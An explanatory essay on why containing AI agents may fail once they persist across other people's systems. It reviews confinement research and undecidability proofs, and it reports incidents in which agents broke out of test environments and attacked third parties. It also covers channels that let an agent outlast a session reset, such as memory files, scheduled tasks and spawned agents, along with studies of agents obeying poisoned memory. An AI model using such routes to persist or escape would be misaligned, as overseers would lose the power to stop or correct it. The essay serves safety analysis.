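# Why containment of AI agents fails once they persist across the internet

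## What is containment, and what would it mean for it to fail structurally?

Containment, in AI safety, means keeping an AI agent's effects inside a boundary and keeping the power to stop it. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs, sending email, editing files or buying things. Engineers have built boundaries around untrusted software for half a century, and most proposals for containing AI borrow from that work. A newer argument is that such boundaries fail once agents work across the internet, even when nobody has made a mistake, because an agent can leave notes, copies or running programs on machines that belong to many different owners. Its activity can then persist, meaning that it continues after the original session or account is closed or the original machine is shut down.

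### What an agent consists of

A firm might use an agent to handle its customers' email. The agent runs on a model, which is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. For most of the strongest commercial models, only the developer and perhaps a cloud company or two have the file, so the firm sends text to their servers and gets text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody controls the file after its release.

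The weights need surrounding software to feed the model text, read its replies and turn some of them into actions. The firm may have written that software, bought it, or assembled it from free components. Because the weights do not normally change as the agent works, its memory is usually a set of text files or a database that the software loads when a session begins. The firm or a software vendor stores this memory. The agent also has credentials, the passwords and access keys that other services use to recognise it. The email provider and the payment company each issue their own, and each can revoke only those it issued. In this example, computing power comes from at least two places, since the model runs in a data centre and the surrounding software might run on a laptop in the firm's office.

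Switching the agent off is therefore less simple than it sounds. If the developer refuses to serve the model, the firm can attach the same memory and credentials to a different one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed at length how an agent's parts are scattered. It says that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, a view of what is going on and the authority to act. When an agent is built from several suppliers' components, these can be split between different organisations, and someone else may hold the logs that a supervisor needs.

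### The places that earlier proposals guarded

The containment problem is older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as the program writing to a file that its owner reads later. Less obviously, a program can encode a message in the amount it bills the customer, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can measure.

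Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. He also considered total isolation, which would forbid the program to call any other, but dismissed it as "quite impractical". Instead, he trusted the supervisor, the part of the system that runs everything else, to find each channel through which data could leak and either block it or limit how much it could carry. He conceded that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Lampson was concerned with data leaking from one computer with one supervisor that the customer trusted, and did not consider whether the program itself might continue running elsewhere.

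Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the problem to AI. He took up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of whether people could study a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, without anything leaking out. He proposed a protocol for confining such an AI more securely in a sealed machine, which might delay the harm. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay on such protocols, he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers a little more time.

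The "oracle AI" in Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) is restricted to answering questions and does not otherwise act in the world, so the only channel to guard is the one between the AI and the person using it. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, identifies that person as the weak point, because the oracle could trick them or they could come to depend on it. The paper still rates oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs.

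In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) described a laboratory testing an AI of roughly human ability on a cluster of machines, connected to one another but not to the internet, with a trusted enforcer program on each. They sorted protective measures by how much they burdened the researchers. Heavy containment might mean allowing the AI only a few yes/no answers and shuffling them before anyone reads them, an idea from Yampolskiy's earlier work. Light containment means ordinary tools such as firewalls and virtual machines (simulated computers in which a program can run apart from the real one). Every major virtualization and sandboxing tool they checked had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Even with the cluster disconnected from the internet, the AI might still tamper with the tests, the monitoring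 or the hardware. They agreed with the sceptics that containment is no long-term solution, but wanted it for testing until developers could build an AI that did not need containing.

Each of these proposals secures an environment that one party runs. The email agent has no such environment, because its job is to change things on other people's machines.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

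Headlines in 2026 used "escape" and "going rogue" for quite different events. In the October essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four types. He says breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical.

Breaking in means getting into someone else's system without permission, as human criminals do every day. Fortune (2026) reported that agents created fake profiles and attacked service providers during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

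An agent breaks out when it acts outside its permitted boundary while still running on its developer's machines. For example, an agent that is supposed to have no internet access has broken out if it reaches a public website. The developer can still end a breakout by stopping the machines. A breakout can lead to a break-in. *AI models broke out of a testing environment and attacked a third party* (Bloch, 2026) summarises an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and then hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

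In a full escape, the agent runs on machines that its developer cannot switch off. For example, a copy of the model's weights might run on rented servers under an account the developer doesn't know about. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that very little research addresses what to do once an AI system operates outside human control.

In insider infiltration, an AI uses its legitimate access to a company's systems against that company. For example, a coding agent inside an AI company might quietly weaken the safeguards on the next model. Securing the boundary doesn't prevent this, because the AI doesn't need to cross it.

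These categories are based on where an agent gets to, but much of the case against containment concerns what it leaves behind. An agent that breaks out for an hour and leaves something that still works on an outside system has not fully escaped, but stopping the developer's machines does not necessarily undo what it did.

### Accidental and structural failure

Suppose an administrator leaves a firewall open by mistake and an agent goes through it. This failure is accidental, and correcting the setting restores the boundary.

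A structural failure of containment is one that would remain if engineers repaired every known flaw in the boundary, because it results from what the agent is connected to and who can stop it. Suppose the firewall works as designed and lets the agent post to a public website, because posting is the agent's job. A week later, another company's agent reads the post and follows an instruction in it. The firewall has no fault to fix. Babcock and colleagues drew a similar line in their standards for containment systems, which could need a few simple bugfixes but had to be secure once those were made.

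Much of the commentary on the 2026 incidents treats them as accidents. The law professor Jess Miers (2026), in a thread on the social network Bluesky, attributed most if not all of them to engineers misconfiguring their own test environments, and compared the agents to a robot dog nudging a door that was already open. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, attributes an Anthropic case to misconfiguration but classifies the OpenAI one as exploited containment. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten went further, arguing that every software break-in in history, except those using stolen passwords, exploited a missing check, so a perfect sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted programs) is possible, though very hard to build.

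That may well be right about sandboxes, but it doesn't apply to the permitted post, where no check was missing. The same goes for the repairs that followed the summer's breakouts. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, notes that the laboratories quickly locked things down, and argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Locking down is the correct response to an accident, but its effect on a structural failure depends on how many of the agent's outside connections it removes.

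A boundary can also look sound when it is inspected and still fail over time. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives an example with four computers, numbered 0 to 3, where a defender wants to keep 0 and 1 apart from 2 and 3. At even-numbered steps, the live links join 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. At odd-numbered steps, they join 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. A defender who inspects at an even step sees no link across the divide and blocks nothing, but a message can still travel from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 3 in two steps. A defender who knows the schedule and has authority over the links can separate the halves by permanently blocking 0–2 and 1–3. If those two links belong to different owners or appear on no schedule, the defender can't do this. Takashita applies the same reasoning to an agent that works in sessions. There is nothing to cut while the agent is idle, so containment depends on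 how it reaches its next activation.

A structural failure of containment can still be avoided by cutting the agent's connections, but the agent then loses much of what made it useful. The claim that containment fails structurally is also different from the one that *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defends with computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot decide.

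### The argument in five premises

The argument that containment fails structurally is scattered across many works, most of them about narrower questions. The version below is a reconstruction and shouldn't be attributed in full to any single author. Its premises are empirical, and each could turn out to be false.

1. *A useful agent must write to systems outside its boundary.* Writing covers any lasting change, such as a sent email, a payment or an edit to shared code. Lampson's verdict on total isolation is an early relative of this premise, and Babcock and colleagues expected that laboratories in a race would refuse heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. The premise is false if agents can earn their keep by reading and answering only, as the oracle was meant to. It is also false if people can check everything that leaves the boundary without losing what made the agent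 worth having.

2. *What the agent writes can start or steer later agents.* A line in a memory file would count, and so would a scheduled task or a web page that some other agent takes as an instruction. Takashita counted six channels through which one agent survives a reset, which wipes an agent's working state and starts it again from a known point. None of the six was the network. For this premise to fail, every session would have to begin clean, as Lampson's memoryless rule demands, and agents would have to treat what they read as information and never as an order.

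3. *Those systems belong to many parties, none of whom can stop everything.* A chokepoint, a single place or party through which an agent can be stopped, would refute this. If every session has to call a model that only one developer serves, that developer is a chokepoint, however widely the agent's notes have spread. The developer of an open-weight model has no such switch. Many owners who acted together, and fast enough, could amount to a chokepoint too.

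4. *Copying outpaces removal.* If each copy produces new ones at a rate *r* and defenders remove copies at a rate *d*, the number grows in proportion to *e*^((*r* − *d*)*t*), where *t* is time, so what matters is whether *r* is larger than *d*. Takashita finds a similar threshold for an agent that can start other agents, subject to approval. If each agent asks to start *b* others and gets approval with probability *p*, it has *pb* successors on average. Below one, the line dies out. Above one, it can keep growing unless something caps the total number of activations. With four requests per agent, the threshold is an approval rate of 25%. The premise fails if defenders remove copies at least as fast as new ones appear, or if money or hardware runs out first. It may hold for one kind of copy and not another, since a text file can be copied almost anywhere while the weights of a large model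 need expensive machines to run on.

5. *Agents have reasons to keep running, or the ones that keep running are the ones that remain.* The first half is about motive. Babcock and colleagues start from the thesis of "basic AI drives", according to which an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, because these help with the goal. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), warns of incentives to tamper with tests and to make copies on the internet. The second half requires no motive. If a thousand agents leave things lying about on other people's machines and a few of those things happen to restart, the few are what anyone will find a year later. To refute the premise, a critic has to defeat both halves: agents would have to be indifferent to being stopped, and whatever they left behind by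 chance would have to die out on its own.

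## Can it be proved that containment is impossible?

A mathematical proof that containment is impossible would be harder to dispute than an argument from five empirical premises, and computer scientists have offered two well-known candidates. Fred Cohen proved limits on stopping computer viruses in the 1980s, and Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to superintelligence in 2021. The core mathematics is sound in both cases, but critics dispute how relevant it is to containing an actual machine.

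### How far an infection can travel

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen got one working in 1983 after eight hours of work and, with permission, ran five tests on a shared Unix computer. Each test gave him full rights over the system in under an hour. He avoided using software flaws because he wanted to test whether the security policy itself would fail. In 1984 he repeated the exercise on a machine with a military-style policy against leaking secrets to people with lower clearance. The virus moved from a lower security level to a higher one, which the policy allows.

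His theory attributes these results to three properties of the system. First, users share information. Second, shared information can be passed on, so if Alice can send files to Bob and Bob can send files to Carol, Alice's file can reach Carol, whether or not Bob realises it. Third, a recipient can run what arrives as a program, because there is no fundamental difference between data and code. Where all three hold, an infection can spread wherever information can flow from its starting point.

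Taking away any one of the three stops the spread but makes the system less useful. Without sharing, every user works alone. A system that can only display files is immune, which might suit a mail service but not a software company. Cohen was more hopeful about limiting onward flow. One of his schemes counts how many times information has been passed on and makes it unusable beyond a set number. But tracing information exactly is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in large cases, so a real system has to estimate. If it estimates cautiously, it blocks some harmless files, and people can share less and less until they are nearly isolated. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only policy anyone could then prove safe.

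An email agent has all three properties: it takes in text from strangers, may act on instructions in that text, and sends text to others. An ordinary mail program displays such instructions without acting on them.

### A virus that contradicts its detector

If a system can't prevent infection, its owner might hope to detect it. Cohen had already shown the limits of detection in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Suppose a perfect detector, *D*, exists. Given any program, *D* always finishes and returns "virus" if the program infects others and "not a virus" if it doesn't.

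Cohen's contradictory program begins by running *D* on its own code. If *D* returns "virus", the program exits without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If *D* returns "not a virus", the program infects another file, so it is a virus. *D* is wrong in both cases and has no third result to return, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, doesn't avoid this problem. A compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable programs) fits Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so the detector has to judge the input, which leads to the same contradiction.

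The theorem doesn't imply that defenders lose. Cohen also observed that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, although no detector catches every virus. This describes an arms race, in which defenders may do well or badly.

### The harm-deciding problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

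Harming people is such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues define a function *Harm*(*R*, *D*), which returns "true" if running program *R* on input *D* would harm humans and "false" if it would not. A second function, *Control*, blocks *R* in the first case and lets it run in the second. They then show that *Harm* cannot exist:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and suppose somebody wants to know whether *T* halts on *I*.
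2. Write a program called *HaltHarm*, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation and afterwards runs a routine that harms people.
3. If *T* halts, *HaltHarm* reaches the harmful routine. If *T* runs forever, it never gets there, and nobody comes to harm.
4. Apply *Harm* to *HaltHarm* with the input (*T*, *I*). The result is "true" exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
5. *Harm* would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible.

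The proof doesn't require running *HaltHarm*, because the contradiction comes from inspecting it. To extend the result from programs in general to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and receives inputs as varied as the state of the world.

The answer depends largely on what "containable" means. In the paper, a machine is containable if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm *and otherwise allows it to act*. By that definition, a supervisor who refuses to run anything has failed to contain the machine, even though it is perfectly contained in the ordinary sense.

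The claim also softened. The 2016 preprint by Alfonseca and colleagues says that "containment" is impossible in principle. The 2021 version narrows this to "total containment" and concedes that approximate methods might be good enough, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much stronger than the 2021 claim.

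### Every program, or the ones people run?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER also responds to the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, saying that engineers could build it not to.

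The same objection defeats some newer arguments. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a laptop is expressive enough to run programs whose halting nobody can determine, and it nearly always runs programs that behave as expected.

CSER's suggestion that an AI need not run arbitrary programs has held up less well, because much of a coding agent's job is now to write and run new programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that submits small programs to a gatekeeper, which has to decide from the code whether each may run. One of his example programs searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds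 one. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

Programs like this seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those he could classify. Random toy programs are a poor guide to what agents write, as he acknowledges, but his conclusion that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical" is plausible. CSER is right about an agent that is merely doing its job, but the worst case is what matters if an agent writes code to get past its gatekeeper.

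### Programs that must stop

Engineers might avoid the halting problem by running only programs that are certain to halt. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no procedure can check every possible AI, and propose building AIs from parts with proven properties. A single pass through a neural network always finishes because it takes a fixed number of operations. An agent runs the network in a loop, which might never end unless the number of steps is capped. A "judge" function can then inspect each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default. The paper was published in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

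Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this only shifts the difficulty. Checking one finite system is possible in principle but can take an impractical amount of computation. Chess has a finite number of positions, around 10^44 by his figure, and no computer will ever check them all. The problem becomes undecidable again if the guarantee must cover all possible finite systems. Engineers may not need a guarantee that broad, since they know which machine they are using. Gumbau Mezquita thinks they do need it for an AI that rewrites itself, because nobody knows in advance what it will become. His argument is a serious one for self-improving systems but weaker for today's agents, whose weights normally stay fixed while they work.

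Finite systems are hard to check even when programs don't modify themselves. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for at most *T* steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for *T* steps, but no checker that is always right can be much faster. The proof reuses Cohen's trick, in which a program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the result predicts. Without a time limit, a program with *m* bits of memory can pass through up to 2^*m* states before it repeats itself, and a perfect checker may need about that many steps. For 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, that is roughly 10^90 steps.

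Melo and colleagues' filter avoids this drawback because it judges each output as it appears, without having to predict the whole run. They admit that its weak point is the judge. Whether an email does harm may depend on what its recipients, or their own agents, do with it next week, which the judge can't see from the output.

### What caution costs

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly, because it can refuse any program it cannot verify. The impossibility proofs don't rule out safety for such a gatekeeper. The proofs guarantee only that it will refuse some harmless programs.

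Pérez-Acle makes this precise. Let *P* be the set of all programs that obey the rules, and *O* the smaller set that the gatekeeper has to admit for the system to do its job. The gatekeeper needs a list *A*, checkable by machine, that includes all of *O* and nothing outside *P*, or in symbols *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run inside an operating system's core, already uses such a list, admitting only programs it can prove safe. The dispute over computability is then about whether a machine-checkable list can include all the programs needed for useful work.

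For any reliable rulebook *n* bits long, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A reliable rulebook can never issue that certificate, because it would be false, so the program never performs the action. Nobody needs this program, though, so the theorem alone doesn't show that caution rules out useful programs.

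His measurements are more informative, though they are still far from real agents. He used tiny simulated machines, and the crudest checkable rule for safety admitted only those with no forbidden action anywhere in them. With three internal states, this rule let through 71.9% of the safe machines. With five, it let through 47.3%. For a rule about keeping a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These figures come from deliberately simple lists of admitted machines, and better methods reject fewer safe ones. But guaranteeing secrecy excluded a much larger share of safe machines than guaranteeing the absence of one named action.

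Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds a similar divide for agents that use tools such as email and bank transfers. A gate that inspects each action beforehand can enforce a daily cap on payments exactly, because it only has to count. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because any method of judging whether a text contains personal data makes mistakes. Blocking fewer harmless emails means missing more harmful ones, and the available information limits how good this trade-off can be under any rule. A statistical guarantee against misses may require blocking everything. Ray also identifies rules that no such gate can enforce, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't recall a payment once it has gone out, and holding it back would also stop payments that somebody was going to confirm.

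Caution can also limit an AI's reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) that a deterministic system that is both accurate and trusted cannot reason at a human level about whether particular programs halt.

Caution doesn't always make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an agent that became safer and completed more tasks when its developers added a few small fixed checks, because the checks blocked the action that would have silently corrupted the data. This is to be expected where the rules are clear and the relevant facts are in a database. Caution is likely to reduce usefulness more in open-ended work among strangers, where the harm an action does depends on its meaning and on what other people do later. None of the proofs quantifies how much usefulness is lost.

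A program on a sealed machine that can send nothing out is contained even if nobody can predict what it will do. Cutting the power also stops a program regardless of the halting problem, which concerns whether a program would stop if left alone. Alfonseca and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that sealing a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, would mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. That may be true, but it is an economic argument, and it leads back to the first premise of the structural argument, that a useful agent has to write to systems outside its boundary.

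### Prediction and persistence

Even if all these objections failed and perfect prediction were the only acceptable form of safety, it would not follow that an agent persists once it gets out. An agent that is impossible to predict can still stop for good when its developer, the only holder of its weights, switches off the servers. Conversely, Cohen completely understood his viruses, some of which were under 100 bytes long, yet they could spread through everything their users shared. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about "persistence" concerns whether a safety property survives when an AI modifies itself, not whether the AI survives on other people's machines.

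Cohen's result about information flow is more useful to the structural argument than any of the undecidability proofs, because it concerns where something can go and doesn't depend on predicting what it will do. But it gives only an outer limit on the places an infection could reach if everyone along the way ran what they received. The structural argument also needs evidence from real agents and systems about how many of those places an agent's traces actually reach, whether the traces still work when they get there, and whether the owners delete them faster than new ones appear.

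## How does an agent outlast a reset of its session?

Operators reset software to clear whatever has gone wrong. Resetting an agent discards the text the model was working from and leaves its weights unchanged, so anything one session passes to the next has to be stored somewhere the reset doesn't reach.

### What a new session starts from

A model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". An email agent that relied on the model alone would start a new session on Tuesday without any memory of what it had promised a customer on Monday.

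Developers therefore add memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes a folder of files that developers keep on their own systems and that Claude can read, edit and delete. Turning the tool on automatically adds an instruction for Claude to check the folder before doing anything else, and to assume that a reset could wipe out unrecorded progress at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and every later session read it at the start and update it before finishing.

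The software around the model keeps records even if the model writes no notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with three parts: a log of everything that happened in the session, a program that calls the model, and a sandbox where the model's code runs. The engineers first put all three in one container, a sealed package of software, but they lost the session whenever the container failed, so they moved the log outside it. Now, if the program that calls the model crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and tidies the agent's memories.

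Coding agents also get information from the project they work on. *Memorix* (2026) lists files of standing instructions stored with the code, along with patches, intermediate results and other leftovers that agents often reread in later sessions.

Text files alone can carry a good deal from one session to the next. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents on a simulated island for thirty hours with no assigned goal. Every hour they reset the session and restored the island, but kept each agent's files. They compared these agents with thirteen fresh ones that had the same weights but empty memory files. Given an hour to get objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the fresh ones 3.5.

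Another task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island had enough blocks for only two, but throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same. The files also contained mistakes. One agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note.

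Stored text can carry instructions too. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied personal-assistant agents whose memory files or scheduled tasks had picked up unwanted instructions from outside. They tested five models over five fresh sessions and found no steady decline in how often the agents acted on the stored instructions. This is unsurprising, since each session reads the same text. The models differed widely in how readily they saved such an instruction, but most usually followed it once it was saved. When the researchers told three of the models that they could inspect and edit the stored entries, none of the three deleted anything.

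### The instantaneous cut and the temporal cut

An operator who inspects an agent between sessions sees nothing running, although the next session may continue where the last one stopped. Takashita offers a way to measure what this inspection misses. He divides a network whose links change over time into two halves that a defender wants to keep apart. *C*(*t*) is the set of links live at time *t* that connect the two halves.

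- The *instantaneous cut* is |*C*(*t*)|, the number of crossing links that an inspector would find at time *t*.
- The *temporal cut* over a period *W* is |⋃ *C*(*t*)| for all *t* in *W*, the number of different links that cross at any time during the period. A defender who doesn't know the schedule has to block all of them permanently.

In his example, four computers have alternating links, and the divide separates computers 0 and 1 from 2 and 3. The instantaneous cut is 0 at even steps and 2 at odd steps, when the links 0–2 and 1–3 both cross the divide. The temporal cut over the two steps is 2, whichever step the inspector sees.

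If a fixed ring joined the same computers in the order 0–1–2–3–0, the links 1–2 and 3–0 would always cross. Both cuts would be 2, and an inspector would see the whole problem at any time. Somebody who knows the changing network's schedule can defend it with fewer blocks on average, because it needs two blocks at odd steps and none at even steps, an average of one at a time.

The gap widens as the network grows. Takashita simulates 16,384 computers whose links rotate through a 14-step cycle, with crossing links active at only one step. An inspector finds no crossing link 93% of the time, but the temporal cut is 8,192. A defender who knows the exact schedule keeps an average of 8,192/14, or about 585, blocks in place. If that defender's clock is one step slow, the blocks are never in place when the crossing links are active, and containment always fails. Watching half the cycle and blocking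 whatever appears works half the time.

Takashita designed this wiring, but some data centres use optical networks that rotate in a similar way, connecting every pair of computer racks directly once per cycle. With *n* racks, the temporal cut of such a schedule is *n* − 1 times the average instantaneous cut. For the internet as a whole, he found a temporal cut only about 1.5 to 1.6 times the instantaneous one, using monthly records of how its component networks connected between September 2024 and September 2026. A snapshot is therefore a reasonable guide to the internet's wiring, but a poor guide to a boundary that is closed nearly all the time and opens briefly.

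### Air gaps and resets

An air-gapped computer has no network connection, and people carry data to it on media such as USB sticks. In Takashita's terms, its instantaneous cut is zero except during a transfer. Its temporal cut includes every route by which media ever cross the gap, even when an inspector correctly reports that the machine isn't connected. The Stuxnet malware reached an isolated industrial network on removable media.

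Staff defending an air gap decide when to carry something across and can easily inspect it then, whereas defenders of a rotating network don't control the schedule. The air gap is still exposed to routes that nobody listed, such as signals sent through sound or heat, a problem Lampson recognised in 1973.

A reset separates an agent's sessions much as an air gap separates a computer from a network. The agent can get across when software loads its old notes into a new session or a scheduled task starts one. The program that loads the notes could inspect them at that point, but this would cover only the notes that pass through it. If the email agent writes to a customer and the customer replies, the agent's own words may return quoted at the bottom of an ordinary email.

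### An inventory of one coding agent

Takashita wanted to find out how many such routes a working agent has, so he asked the commercial coding agent he had used in preparing his paper to list every tool available to it in one session. The agent sorted the tools into ten classes by effect, and he recorded which effects would survive a reset.

It listed 143 tools, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 appeared after the agent searched for more. The first 43 already covered all ten classes of effect, although Takashita had expected the later tools to add effects that an early inspection would miss. Six of the ten classes survive a reset, and 66 of the tools produce effects in those six. The table counts each tool once, under its most lasting effect.

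| What the tool does | Number of tools | What remains after a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, runs programs or reaches the network | 72 | Nothing |
| Writes files in the sandbox | 5 | Nothing, because the files last only for the session |
| Sends messages | 10 | The delivered message |
| Changes the code repository, changes an external service or publishes | 46 | The change or the publication |
| Schedules later activity | 4 | A task that wakes the agent |
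| Starts another agent | 6 | The other agent |

Takashita removed the tools classed as reaching the network from a list, and all six persistence channels remained. The test did not involve disconnecting a machine, which would normally stop an agent from sending messages, publishing or changing external services. The result still shows that an operator can take away an agent's web access and leave it many ways to affect its next session.

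A message or a change to the code does not affect an agent until one reads it, whereas a scheduled task starts a session by itself. Starting another agent can also lead to growth, which Takashita models separately.

The numbers come from one author, one environment and one session. The agent classified the tools itself from their descriptions, nobody observed an actual reset, and the list leaves out permission settings that might block individual calls. The total would differ in another setup, so the kinds of channel in the table are more informative. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of thirteen coding agents, found three that run commands directly on the user's computer with no isolation. On such a machine, an ordinary saved file would also outlast the session, so seven classes would survive instead of six.

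### The work and the traces

Takashita argues that these channels are hard to close because the agent does its work through them. A coding agent has to change a repository, and an email agent has to send messages. Blocking those actions would stop the agent from carrying information past a reset, but it would also make the agent useless. This supports the first premise of the structural argument, that a useful agent must write to systems outside its boundary.

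This evidence supports the second premise only in part. The premise requires an agent's writing to be able to start or steer later agents, but most of the surviving effects don't start an agent. They matter if a later session reads and acts on them. The experiments by Cloos and colleagues and Xu and colleagues show that stored text does steer later sessions when the software loads it as memory or as a task. They don't measure how often an agent would come across a stray repository comment or public post and treat it as an instruction.

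An agent does not need every channel for its work. A coding agent can fix bugs without a scheduler or the power to start other agents. An operator could remove both without losing much, but would find it harder to give up the repository.

Undoing an agent's work doesn't always remove its traces either. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a restaurant its user's address while trying to book a table. The booking falls through and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address. They also warn that deletion becomes harder as an agent's memory gets mixed up with its current tasks.

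### Agents that leave less behind

Some agents do useful work without writing anything themselves. Agentless, one of the thirteen systems in *Inside the Scaffold*, repairs software through a fixed series of steps. At each step, a program prompts the model for text without carrying over any earlier conversation, and the model never runs commands itself. Aider gives its model no tools, and the user chooses the files and reviews the proposed edits.

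These systems are counterexamples to the first premise if "write" means that the model's own actions change something. But the finished patch lasts just as long no matter who applies it. The operator gains a point at which a person or a fixed program can refuse the change. This check is very useful when the output is a ten-line repair that somebody reads properly, and much less useful when there is too much code for anyone to read.

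Deleting an agent's environment resets the agent only if its memory is stored there. Five of the thirteen agents run their commands in containers that an operator can delete. But the hosted service that Anthropic describes stores the session log outside the container, so deleting the container doesn't reset the agent. If the model continues, the service creates a new container.

Five of the thirteen agents keep no memory between runs. Four of these exist for benchmarks, where every task is separate and forgetting does no harm. The fifth, OpenHands, is also popular for everyday development, so many developers evidently accept an agent without memory. OpenHands still reads project instructions that users have written. "No memory" here means only that the agent's software maintains no store between runs. If such an agent commits code to a shared repository, its next session may well start from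 that code.

The most thorough option is to wipe every store along with the agent. The fresh agents on the simulated island show the effect, because with empty files they had none of the experienced agents' knowledge and generally did worse. But the researchers controlled the island and all the files, and the agents had no internet access. The operator of an email agent can delete its notes and logs but not the messages in other people's inboxes. Where one party holds all the stores, wiping them defeats the second premise but also erases anything useful the agent had learned.

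Even a complete wipe of the session leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the agent still tends to do similar things. Twelve of the thirteen island agents separately worked out and recorded the same jumping technique. An agent may therefore rediscover what was in its notes even when nothing from the earlier session has persisted.

### Whether deployed software guards its memory

Operators can inspect what goes into an agent's memory only if their software gives them a place to do it. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Using documentation, source code and published security research, two raters scored each of six safeguards in each toolkit as on by default, available if the developer configures it, or absent. They agreed well across the 18 scores (Cohen's kappa was 0.81,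 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and a third rater helped settle the differences.

| Safeguard | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy check between planning and acting | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limits on which tools a session may use, and how | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Checks on what enters long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
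| Security checks wherever data passes between components | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Authenticated messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitoring for abnormal behaviour | Optional | Optional | Optional |

No toolkit had any of the six on by default, and none checked what entered memory. The OpenAI toolkit's score needs careful interpretation because the audit found that the toolkit had no memory layer of its own. It therefore did not ship with an unguarded memory, but a developer who adds memory has to add the checks too.

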